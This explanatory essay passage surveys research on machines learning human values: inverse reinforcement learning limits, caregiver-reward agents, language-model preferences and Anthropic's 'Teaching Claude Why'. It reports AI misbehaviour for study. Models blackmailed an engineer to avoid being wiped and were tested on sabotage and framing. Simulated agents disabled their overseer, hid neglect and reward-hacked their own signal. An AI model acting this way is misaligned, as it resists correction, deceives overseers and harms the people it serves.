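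The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since its newest language model was GPT-4o and its raters were all English-speaking internet users in the United States. The learner also had an easier task than Oliveira's agents, because it could learn what people valued directly from their ratings.

### Learning the values of a whole society

Oliveira and colleagues grouped people by ethnicity, which explained little of the variation in how much they shared. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) instead use an algorithm to find the groups. They assume that members of a society broadly agree on what each value means but give the values different weights. The algorithm uses people's comparisons of pairs of options to learn one shared scale for each value and a set of weights for each group.

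Suppose travellers care about comfort and speed. Train A scores 0.9 for comfort and 0.3 for speed, and train B scores 0.4 and 0.8.

| Weights (comfort, speed) | Train A | Train B |
|---|---|---|
| First group: 0.7, 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Second group: 0.3, 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Average of both: 0.5, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The first group prefers A and the second prefers B, but a machine using the average weights would be indifferent between them and would represent neither group. Putting each person in a separate group, however, would hardly describe a society. The algorithm therefore looks for groups whose weights reproduce their members' choices well and differ clearly from each other. The researchers tested it on real data about train journeys and checked whether the groups reflected people's reasons for travelling, such as shopping or business. Choosing a comfortable train is very different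 from caring about fairness, although the same arithmetic could apply to both.

A second paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), adds inverse reinforcement learning. Its algorithm first learns from comparisons what each value means, then infers from an agent's behaviour how much weight the agent gives to each one. In one simulation, firefighters balance professionalism against saving as many lives as possible, for example when deciding whether to enter a building they know little about to evacuate the people inside. In the other, drivers on part of Shanghai's road network weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned meanings reproduced more than 98% of the correct preferences in the firefighter simulation and all of them in the driving one.

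The firefighters and drivers were all simulated, and the researchers had programmed them to pursue a weighted sum of their values. The algorithm's assumption that behaviour reflects values was therefore correct. In real people, weakness of will, habit and confusion also affect behaviour, and the algorithm cannot measure how much.

### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem remains even for an observer who knows a person's whole policy, $\pi$, including what they would do in situations that never arise. They treat the policy as the product of two things, a reward function $R$, which describes what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and weaknesses. Together they give

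$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer knows $\pi$ and wants to find $R$. Consider a man who takes the cake every time someone offers it to him:

| Explanation | Reward for taking | Reward for leaving | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is rational and likes cake | 1 | −1 | Choose the option with the higher reward |
| He is weak-willed and wishes he would leave it | −1 | 1 | Take any cake within reach |
| He is perversely irrational and hates cake | −1 | 1 | Choose the option with the lower reward |

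All three explanations predict that he will take the cake, so offering him more slices, however many, would not show which is true. An assistant meant to serve him should buy cake if the first is true, but hide it if either of the others is.

For any reward function $R$ and any pattern of behaviour $\pi$, let $p$ be the planner that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$. Then $p(R) = \pi$, so every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour.

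It might seem that watching the man in other situations would settle the matter. If he locks the cake in a cupboard and gives his wife the key, he is probably weak-willed. But $\pi$ already includes what he does with the cupboard, and perverse explanations can account for that too. For any planner $p$, define an opposite planner $-p$ by the rule $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

So if we reverse our assumptions about both what the man wants and how he pursues it, we predict exactly the same behaviour. On the reversed account, he loves cake and locks it away because he acts against his own wishes. No sensible person would believe this, but nothing in his behaviour rules it out.

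Inverse reinforcement learning also has milder ambiguities. Adding 10 to every reward, for example, is harmless because it changes neither the person's choices nor their ranking of the options. If a person is rational, observers can remove much of the remaining uncertainty by watching that person in enough different environments. Further observation does not remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found.

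### How bad could the mistake be?

A cautious machine might try to behave in a way that works tolerably well whatever people want. There is a limit to how far this can protect them. Let $V_R(\sigma)$ be the total reward a person can expect, by their own reward function $R$, if the machine follows policy $\sigma$. The machine's regret is how far this falls short of the best it could have done:

$$\text{Reg}(\sigma, R) = \max_{\tau} V_R(\tau) - V_R(\sigma)$$

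Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for any policy the machine might choose, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible:

$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\sigma, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\tau,\,R} \text{Reg}(\tau, R)$$

To see why, choose the reward function $R$ with the largest gap, $M$, between the best policy and the worst. Reversing its sign swaps the best and worst policies. The machine's regrets under $R$ and $-R$ therefore add up to $M$, so at least one is $M/2$ or more.

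In the cake case, suppose the right choice is worth 1 to the man and the wrong one −1, so $M$ is 2. An assistant that always serves cake risks a regret of 2. An assistant that tosses a coin has an expected reward of 0 whatever he wants, so its expected regret is 1, and no policy can guarantee less. This bound describes the worst case, and real systems may usually do better, but a machine with no information about how wants lead to behaviour cannot rule the worst case out.

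A machine that can influence people has a further problem. It could show the man persuasive advertisements, see him buy more cake, and conclude that he likes it. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that a machine may expect to do better by replacing a person's present wishes with ones that are easier to satisfy, if it assigns even a small probability to the altered wishes being genuine.

### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

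Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and prefer the simplest. This principle is known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation as $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The man wants nothing, and his planner is a full description of what he does.
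- He wants to do exactly what he does, and his planner picks whatever is most rewarding at that moment.
- He hates doing exactly what he does, and his planner picks whatever is least rewarding.

A computer can work out the man's behaviour from any correct explanation $(p, R)$ by applying $p$ to $R$, which takes only a short instruction. So $K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c$, where $c$ is small, and no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each of the three absurd explanations consists of that description plus a few lines of code, so each is close to the minimum length.

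Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is much longer, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to separate this influence from how much they actually like each product. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

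This second part is a conjecture, and one can reasonably object to it. A person's behaviour comes from a brain, so the shortest description of the behaviour might be a description of that brain, including its wants. The three absurd explanations would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. But even if the objection is right, the opposite of the sensible explanation, with every want and the planner reversed, takes only a few more instructions to write. A preference for simplicity therefore gives little protection against an error that would make a machine do the reverse of what people want.

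The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct account of a person's wants and biases, which would make that account the simplest. The theorem therefore applies only to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number, take little code. Most ordinary languages meet this condition, but nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable language. Anyone who built human psychology into a language would be supplying the missing knowledge themselves.

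### Adding assumptions

People constantly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and do not come from observation. These assumptions, which they call normative, cover which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Their result is related to an older philosophical argument that facts alone do not establish what ought to be.

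Some of these assumptions seem easy to supply. In an online discussion of the theorem, one reader described going to the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich when a stab in the gut was also possible. If people mostly do what they want, that choice counts against the perverse explanation. Armstrong agreed that any particular absurd explanation is easy to exclude, but said that a vast number of others remain, and that excluding them all would amount to writing the right answer by hand. The reader thought a few simple constraints might remove most of the dangerous ones. Nobody has settled this, but the cake case shows a limit of such constraints. Assuming that people mostly do what they want rules out the explanation that the man hates cake and eats it out of perversity, but it doesn't show whether he likes cake or lacks willpower.

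Asking people what they value may not settle the question, because what they say is also behaviour that has to be interpreted. Someone who says "I wish I could stop" might be sincere, or might say it because people approve of self-control. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. In the optimistic one, programmers label a few examples of preferences and biases, and the machine uses these to interpret everything people have written about what they want, including which statements are lies or exaggerations. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate. For example, the brain seems to reuse disgust at rotten food in some moral judgments, so the same machinery may produce both a value and a prejudice. The machine would then make mistakes as soon as it moved beyond the labelled cases.

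Sammy Martin, replying to Armstrong, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the man takes the cake but approves when his assistant hides it, the difference probably reflects a bias. This gives the machine a second source of evidence and could reduce the number of labels it needs. The machine still has to assume that his approval is closer to his values than his eating is. That assumption seems right for cake, but the opposite one might better serve a man who disapproves of his own homosexuality because of how he was raised.

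Developers who train language models on people's judgments also have to make this kind of assumption. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, explain that turning stated preferences into a reward function requires a model of how people arrive at those preferences. If the model is wrong, the reward function may be wrong too. Their experiments test whether developers can influence people to express their preferences in ways that fit the model better.

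### Would knowledge of the brain help?

Two people can do the same thing for different reasons, and looking inside their heads might show the difference. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands. She might want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Calling makes sense either way. But if Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code to see whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or because she expected to lose.

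Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, as proved, does not cover evidence of this kind, because the proof concerns an observer who knows only the policy. In an informal version, Armstrong includes a person's "internal brain wiring" in what the observer has studied, and argues that an observer who knows the policy has nothing left to learn. The poker example is a good reason to reject that step, since the two versions of Alice could have the same policy and still want different things.

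Even so, a complete description of the mechanism may not reveal what an agent wants. Armstrong imagines a machine whose entire program is to press one button until someone presses a switch, then press a second button until someone presses the switch again. The machine might want to press the first button, with the switch acting as a kind of coercion. It might want to press the second, with the switch setting it free. Or the switch might change what it wants. Further inspection could not decide between these readings because the whole program is already known.

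A brain gives researchers more evidence than this machine does. It contains signals that strengthen whatever activity came just before them, and researchers have good reasons to treat those signals as reward. With that definition, they could check the perverse explanation of the cake-eater, because a man who worked out how much he hated cake and then chose the worst option would need different brain machinery from one who was simply drawn to sugar. This approach still requires an assumption, but it is now a general definition of what counts as wanting in a brain rather than a guess about one man's rationality. That is an improvement because researchers can test whether the definition makes sense of many different people.

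Byrnes asked Armstrong in 2020 whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that it would not, unless researchers also had a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from a snapshot of the brain. Theories of value formation are partly attempts to supply such a rule. If Sotala is right, researchers should look for concepts that carry a good or bad feeling. If shard theory is right, they should look for several influences on the man's decisions, perhaps including both a pull towards sugar and a long-standing wish to be healthy. Both would be among his values, and there would be no single reward function for a machine to recover, so even with a perfect model of his brain, the assistant would still have to decide whether to buy the cake.

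## Can a machine be brought up to hold values by a caregiver's rewards?

Parents smile, frown, praise and scold, so a child doesn't have to work out what they want just by watching them. A machine could learn from rewards like these too, but with ordinary reinforcement learning, the behaviour should fade once the rewards stop, as it began to in the learner that shared less after being met with silence once. In contrast, a girl whose father taught her to share may still do so long after he has died.

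Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, propose that children learn to predict their caregivers' rewards and later use those predictions to reward themselves. They tested the idea on a simulated agent that looks for a green square in a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. The agent loses 0.045 for each move forward and nothing for turning on the spot. The caregiver is a rule in the program that gives the agent 0.4 whenever it reaches the green square. This rule is active during the socialisation phase, which lasts 6,000 episodes of up to 20 steps, and is removed for the autonomous phase that follows.

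At each step the agent receives

$$U = R_e + P \cdot R_s + (1-P) \cdot R_i$$

Here $R_e$ is the reward from the environment, which in this case is only the cost of moving, and $R_s$ is the caregiver's reward. $R_i$ is the agent's own prediction of what the caregiver would have given. $P$ is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. Suppose the agent moves forward onto the green square:

- With the caregiver present, it receives −0.045 + 0.4 = 0.355.
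- With the caregiver gone and no internal reward, it receives −0.045, so it would do better to turn on the spot all day.
- With the caregiver gone and an accurate internal reward, it receives 0.355 again.

The internal reward comes from a second neural network. During socialisation the agent stores the caregiver's rewards, and the network learns to predict them from the agent's situation and action. Each time the number of stored rewards doubled, the network's error fell about tenfold.

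Rong and Kleiman-Weiner ran the experiment ten times with different random starting points. An ordinary agent learned the task, but its performance fell rapidly to zero after the caregiver left. The agent with the internal reward model kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

### Harder grids and too little teaching

A value should also guide an agent in situations its teachers never covered. To test this, the researchers socialised agents on grids with one obstacle, removed the caregiver, and let them practise for another 6,000 episodes on grids with five obstacles. They measured the reward the caregiver would have given on 100 new episodes. Agents with the internal model did significantly better than agents that had stopped learning when the caregiver left. They did not differ significantly from agents that the caregiver kept rewarding, though ten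 runs are too few to show that the two groups were equally good.

The internal model helps because judging one step is easier than planning a whole route. An agent's old routes may fail on a crowded grid, but it can still judge what counts as success and use that judgment to find new routes. Similarly, a girl who changes schools may know she wants to be fair before she has worked out what fairness requires there.

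The result was different when the researchers trained the internal model on only a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward rose, but the agent reached the green square less and less often. The model had mistakenly learned to reward certain movements, and the agent walked in loops to collect that reward. This is reward hacking of the agent's own signal, and the agent could not detect it because it had no other measure of success.

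Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when the burden of one more reward on the caregiver and the learner would outweigh the improvement to the learner's internal model. Neither the caregiver nor the learner can calculate this well, because the benefit depends on situations the learner hasn't met yet. They suggest that cultural evolution could at least produce an estimate of the average benefit over many childhoods.

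### Rewarded for helping

In another version of the experiment, a boulder blocked a second player's path to the green square, and the agent could move it. The caregiver rewarded the agent only when the second player reached the square. After 2,400 episodes the caregiver left, and ordinary agents soon stopped helping. Agents with the internal model kept clearing the path, even in layouts they had not seen before.

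Rong and Kleiman-Weiner describe these agents as having internalised a prosocial value. This is generous, because the agent learned only that a certain arrangement of the grid is good. If the green square began to hurt the other player, the agent would presumably keep clearing the way. They acknowledge that a real parent would more likely praise the child for moving the boulder, and that their agent would then infer that moving boulders was the goal. By contrast, a child usually understands that her father thanked her for moving a chair because her grandmother wanted to sit down.

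Much of the agent's persistence also comes from its design. The formula adds the caregiver's reward directly to everything else the agent pursues, so the researchers built in the wish for social reward that Byrnes tries to explain with Approval Reward. The formula also switches on the internal reward as soon as the caregiver leaves. Any agent with an accurate copy of a reward will keep doing what earns it. The experiment's main contribution is to show that an agent can learn such a copy from feedback, and that the copy can be good enough to teach the agent harder versions of the task.

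The caregiver was also perfectly consistent, and the agent accepted every lesson. Grusec and Goodnow argued that children first have to understand a parent's message and may then accept or reject it. The marble experiment by Ulber and colleagues is also hard for the model to explain, because neither gifts nor praise made children more willing to share afterwards. Gifts could be modelled as rewards from the environment, but the model would still predict a lasting effect of praise, unless the children were already so willing to share that praise could make little difference.

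A coloured square is also much easier to recognise than fairness. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, placing a newcomer in a simulated café or shop with a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as an odd way of queueing. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red cross that everybody can see. After 200 steps of watching and acting, the newcomer has to complete errands without breaking the rule. The best language model in a group that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 55.3% of episodes. The models sometimes learned from their own red crosses but made little use of other people's. Newer models may do better, but the test measures whether a newcomer can work out a rule and follow it, not whether it values the rule.

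### Robots with caregivers

The idea of bringing up a machine goes back to 1950, when Alan Turing proposed building a program like a child's mind and educating it, with rewards and punishments as only part of the teaching (Drechsler and Plump, 2026, *Formal Raising*). Since the 1990s, researchers in developmental robotics have tried to build robots that acquire abilities gradually, through their bodies and contact with people.

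Some robots have had something like a caregiver. *Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot* (Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero, 2014) describes a "baby" robot that asked a person for help when exploring a new place made it too stressed, and studies how it could adjust its requests to how responsive that person was. *Less is More* (2025) describes a simulated caregiver who at first accepts vague pointing at an object and demands more precision after each success. The learner mastered pointing faster than it did with a caregiver who was strict from the start. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a robot can also influence its own upbringing, because its timing, gaze and expression affect the feedback people give it.

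These robots learned to point, explore and use words. More recent work also teaches motor skills. In *Bidirectional Tutoring for Developmental Motor Learning in Robots* (2026), for example, a human tutor guides a robot's movements while the robot is already moving. Zheng (2026) observes in *Intent-driven embodied artificial intelligence* that developmental robotics has focused on how robots acquire abilities and much less on why they should choose one action over another.

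### Agents with needs of their own

Other researchers start from bodily needs. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent has an internal state, such as its energy level, and the reward for an action is how much closer it brings that state to where it should be. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that the same mathematics could cover the need for company, and cites the mouse experiments by Liu and colleagues.

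In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) asked when an agent with such needs would share food. One agent can reach the food and either eats it or passes it to a partner who cannot reach it. At each step, a well-fed agent that does not eat has a 10% chance of becoming hungry. Yoshida and Man set the level of need at about 0.05 for a well-fed agent and 3.00 for a hungry one. Passing food therefore raises a well-fed agent's need by 0.29 on average, a tenth of the difference between the two levels, and brings it nothing in return.

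Telling the agent when its partner was hungry made no difference. In 20 runs, agents with this information still almost never shared. They began to share only when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's need to the agent's own:

$$D = D_{\text{self}} + 0.5\, D_{\text{partner}}$$

Feeding a hungry partner now brings the agent half of 2.94, or 1.47, which outweighs the risk of 0.29. If the agent is hungry too, eating brings it the full 2.94, so an agent that looks one step ahead feeds itself first. Agents that had both the information and the coupling learned to pass food mainly when the partner needed it. The uncoupled agents resemble the prison inmates with psychopathic traits, who could tell right from wrong but gave the difference little weight.

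The researchers then hid the partner's energy level and showed the agent only an "expression", a set of five numbers that both agents' bodies produced in the same way. Because the agent knew its own state, it could learn to read its own expressions, and it then applied what it had learned to its partner. Byrnes thinks people learn to recognise each other's feelings in much this way. In a version where the agent had to carry the food across a small grid, both agents survived for about 2,600 to 2,800 steps with coupling and information, compared with about 350 with information alone. Coupled agents survived for more than 1,100 steps even with an untrained expression reader, and Yoshida and Man cannot fully explain why.

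Sharing in this experiment comes from the 0.5 in the formula, which was not taught by a caregiver and cannot change with experience. *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) instead gives agents a built-in drive for contact. Curiosity alone did not lead the agents to seek each other out, but they did so when they were also rewarded for imitating, influencing and anticipating each other. These rewards also helped them cooperate on tasks that otherwise rewarded only one of them. A drive like this might make a caregiver's attention valuable to an agent, though Fernando and colleagues did not use it to teach their agents anything.

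Giving an agent more elaborate motives does not make it form values either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, gave a simulated household agent seven values adapted from Schwartz's circle. A language model scored it higher on serving its values than an agent driven by needs such as hunger (17.08 against 11.91). But the researchers set the weight of each value, and those weights never change. They also treated benevolence as part of looking after the house, because nobody else lives there.

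### A mother network that leaves

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) is the closest successor to Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has suggested giving machines maternal instincts towards people. Balogh argues that a machine would first have to be the child, and has one network, the mother, train another, the child. People in a small simulated world ask for water, and the child can either bring it or carry on with its own task, which Balogh compares to a video game. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the child has to replace it before bringing it.

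The child's learning depends heavily on how the mother intervenes. If the mother only corrects a mistake by bringing the water in the child's place, the child keeps its reward for playing and does not learn. If the mother also ends the child's turn without any reward, the child learns quickly. The child also acquires a measure of how acceptable each action is for the person affected. The child's own rewards cannot alter this measure, which rules out unacceptable actions whenever a better one is available.

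Balogh uses a veto because a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. If thanks are worth 3 and neglect carries a penalty of 100, the child ignores the request once the reward for its own task exceeds 103. With the veto, the child caused no avoidable harm in any of five runs after the mother had gone, even as the number of people rose from two to four and the reward for its own task from 2 to 60.

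The upbringing itself was less secure. When the child could switch the mother off, it did so unless thanks were worth at least 82% as much as its own task. When Balogh added a way to hide neglect, a child that had learned from reports of people's condition used it at almost every step, causing 22 times the unavoidable harm while the reports showed no harm. A child that judged by people's actual condition did not use hiding to neglect them.

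Balogh also gave the child a great deal of help by supplying the definition of harm, an accurate model of the world and a list of 27 kinds of situation and action. Nothing the child learned could remove the veto. The veto also works differently from a value, because it stops the child from playing while someone is thirsty but doesn't reduce its desire to play.

### Can it reject what it was taught?

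None of these agents reflects on a value it was taught and decides to reject it. Balogh came closest by giving the mother a faulty rule, which was too cautious in one place and had a gap in another. A child whose measure stayed fixed inherited both faults, while one that kept learning from what happened to people corrected them. A child that also learned from its own rewards dropped the excessive caution but exploited the gap in four runs out of five.

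The second child corrected its mother's mistakes only by comparing them with the definition of harm that Balogh had built in, so it could never conclude that the definition was wrong. A ten-year-old who decides that equal shares are unfair when one child did all the work is, by contrast, changing the standard itself. Balogh also found that the strongest guarantee against losing a good rule protects a bad rule equally well, which is Byrnes's dilemma about locking values in.

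In *CitySim* (2025), a language model rewrites each simulated resident's long-term goals every month, or after an event such as a new job, based on the resident's finances, contacts and recent activities. This resembles a person reconsidering their goals, but nobody had brought the residents up to hold the old goals, and the procedure does not include checking whether those goals were right.

Some proposals go further than the experiments. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin and colleagues, 2025) proposes presenting a language model's training text as one continuous first-person experience, with values included from the start. Drechsler and Plump propose adding a ranked list of ethical rules for a program to check, which makes the values easy to inspect but supplies them ready-made. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026)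 recommends guiding the machine strictly at first, then gradually handing decisions over to it and replacing control with negotiation. This proposal is the closest to how parents treat teenagers, but it remains untested.

To reject a lesson, an agent would need something to weigh it against. Rokeach's students changed their ranking of equality after seeing that the ranking conflicted with something else they cared about. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent has only one internal reward and a small penalty for walking, so once the caregiver is gone, it has no grounds for deciding that the caregiver was wrong.

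## Do language models form values the way people do?

The simulated agents that caregivers trained had little to compare a lesson with. Language models have far more, because they learn to predict a vast amount of human writing before anyone teaches them how to behave. That writing includes parents' advice, sermons and court judgments, but also many speeches by villains.

In pretraining, a network learns to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The network gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the penalty $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. A network will predict a story about two children and one cake better if it represents greed as well as what people mean by fairness.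 A pretrained model can therefore write in the voice of a nurse or a swindler, and has no strong tendency to be either.

Children also learn by prediction, if shard theory is right about the cortex, and on Millidge's linguistic account they pick up many of their values through words. But a baby enjoys sweetness and company long before she can name them. A language model has read millions of sentences about hunger, but it has no body to keep alive and no inborn drive that makes a friend's smile rewarding.

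Post-training gives the model a more settled character. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce examples of good answers, much as a child copies an older sister. Learning from feedback usually comes next and is closer to praise and scolding. Training on written principles, such as Claude's constitution, is more like attending a school that explains its rules.

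A child gets all of this mixed together, from people she depends on, while she is also making friends and telling her first lies. As Grusec and Goodnow argued, she can also reject a lesson that seems unfair to her. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers directly, whether or not the model would have rated the lesson as fair.

### Do models have preferences of their own?

If training taught a model only to sound agreeable, its choices between unrelated things should be haphazard. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested this with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed each of 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

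They then looked for a set of scores that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome $x$ has an average score $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for inconsistent answers. The model should prefer $x$ to $y$ with probability

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

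The larger the model, the better such scores predicted choices that the researchers had held back. The largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, in fewer than 1% of the triples tested. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, they named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. Larger models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because developers pretrain them on much the same text.

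Some of the preferences were not ones any developer would have chosen. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives. To get this figure, the researchers fitted a curve $U(N) = a \ln N + b$ to the scores for saving $N$ people from each country. If two curves have $a = 1$ and one lies 2.3 higher, one life on the higher curve is worth ten on the lower, because $\ln 10$ is about 2.3. A moderate gap in scores can therefore produce a large ratio between lives. GPT-4o might also deny any such preference if asked directly.

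Critics objected that many answers depended on which option came first. The researchers had asked every question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always said "A" would count as indifferent between the two options. A harder objection to answer is that a forced choice between two sentences may have little to do with how a model behaves elsewhere.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested that objection. They scored the preferences of seven newer models in the same way, and the scores predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each task was part of a competition, and they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.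 Three other language models compared the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

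The models could write better when the prompt urged them to, but the prospect of a preferred outcome made no detectable difference. Someone who would rather support a cancer charity than a donkey sanctuary may also write equally good appeals for both, out of professional habit. The models may therefore have preferences that did not motivate better work.

In the last row of the table, however, the models did worse work for causes that their post-training had probably taught them to avoid, so some learned aversions did affect their writing. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused. A value has to shape choices across many situations, but these preferences seem to shape choices in only some.

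### When in training do values appear?

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small open models through post-training and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%.

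The largest changes came early in supervised fine-tuning and depended on the examples. The WildChat dataset consists of real conversations with an older OpenAI model that tended to avoid taking sides. After training on it, one model's neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and were close to their peak after only 9% of the training. The Alpaca dataset contains artificial instructions and agreeable answers. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, its neutral answers barely increased, and its supportive answers rose by 15 points. Researchers mainly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them views on immigration. Meltzoff's description of children's values as caught more than taught fits these models rather well.

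The next stage, in which models learn from comparisons between a better and a worse answer, changed their values much less. Bhatia and colleagues tried three algorithms on two popular datasets and concluded that this stage rarely alters a model's values. This slightly overstates their results, since two of the algorithms raised support on climate change by 20 and 27 points. But they give a convincing reason why the changes were usually small. In most pairs, the better and worse answers took the same position and differed in tone, length or style, so the training rarely rewarded one position over another.

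To see whether comparisons *could* change a model's position, the researchers wrote 9,453 prompts' worth of pairs in which one answer supported something and the other opposed it. One algorithm strongly reinforced positions the model already leaned towards, but moved it only part of the way to the opposite position. Another, called PPO, changed support for immigration in one model by at most two points. PPO tries to maximise

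$$\text{reward} - \beta \times \text{distance from the earlier model}$$

When $\beta$ is large, the penalty for changing the model's opinion outweighs the reward. Lowering $\beta$ allowed larger changes, so how much of a model's early training persists depends partly on a setting that developers choose.

Bhatia and colleagues studied political opinions in fairly small models, and a position on immigration is narrower than a value such as fairness. They also started after pretraining, so they could not tell how much each model had already learned from its pretraining text.

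### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic has published a more direct attempt to change how a model acts. In one of its test scenarios, a model working as a company's email assistant reads that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe. Other scenarios tempt the model to sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime.

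Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think the Claude 4 models did this because nearly all of their safety training consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. On their account, when a model had to act on its own in a workplace scenario, it relied on what pretraining had taught it about how such stories go, and many science fiction stories feature machines that refuse to be switched off. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

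The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar temptations. The researchers generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept only the responses in which it behaved well. They also tried a version in which a hidden instruction told the model to dislike deception and to leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned to respond that way without it. These responses discussed the ethics of the situation more openly. Averaged over blackmail, sabotage and framing, Sonnet 4 then misbehaved at these rates:

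| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar temptations, resisted | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar temptations, resisted with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the training in the last row, a user asked for advice and the model helped them think it through, so the AI itself was not in a dilemma. In one example, someone in charge of security for a power grid asks how much automatic defences should be able to do without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains what the engineers should first learn from an earlier blackout, and says that the decision also belongs to operations staff and management. Claude had rewritten its first answer in each conversation to fit the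 relevant part of its constitution. When the researchers left out this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so most of the benefit came from the quality of the answers.

Training on test-like temptations improved the model's score on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, in which an automated investigator tests the model in many other kinds of situation. The model trained on advice did best in those audits, although it had seen far less text. Anthropic saw the same pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

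One likely reason is that similar examples can fit many different lessons. A model that refuses to sabotage a rival in ten thousand stories may have learned to be honest, or it may have learned that emails revealing a convenient secret are bait. Either lesson would produce the same score on a test made of such stories. Examples of advice about copyright disputes and power grids share little except the way of reasoning, so a model can't learn from them by recognising bait. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that training directly on stories like those in the test mostly treats the symptom, and they consider it risky because it spoils the test that would have revealed the problem.

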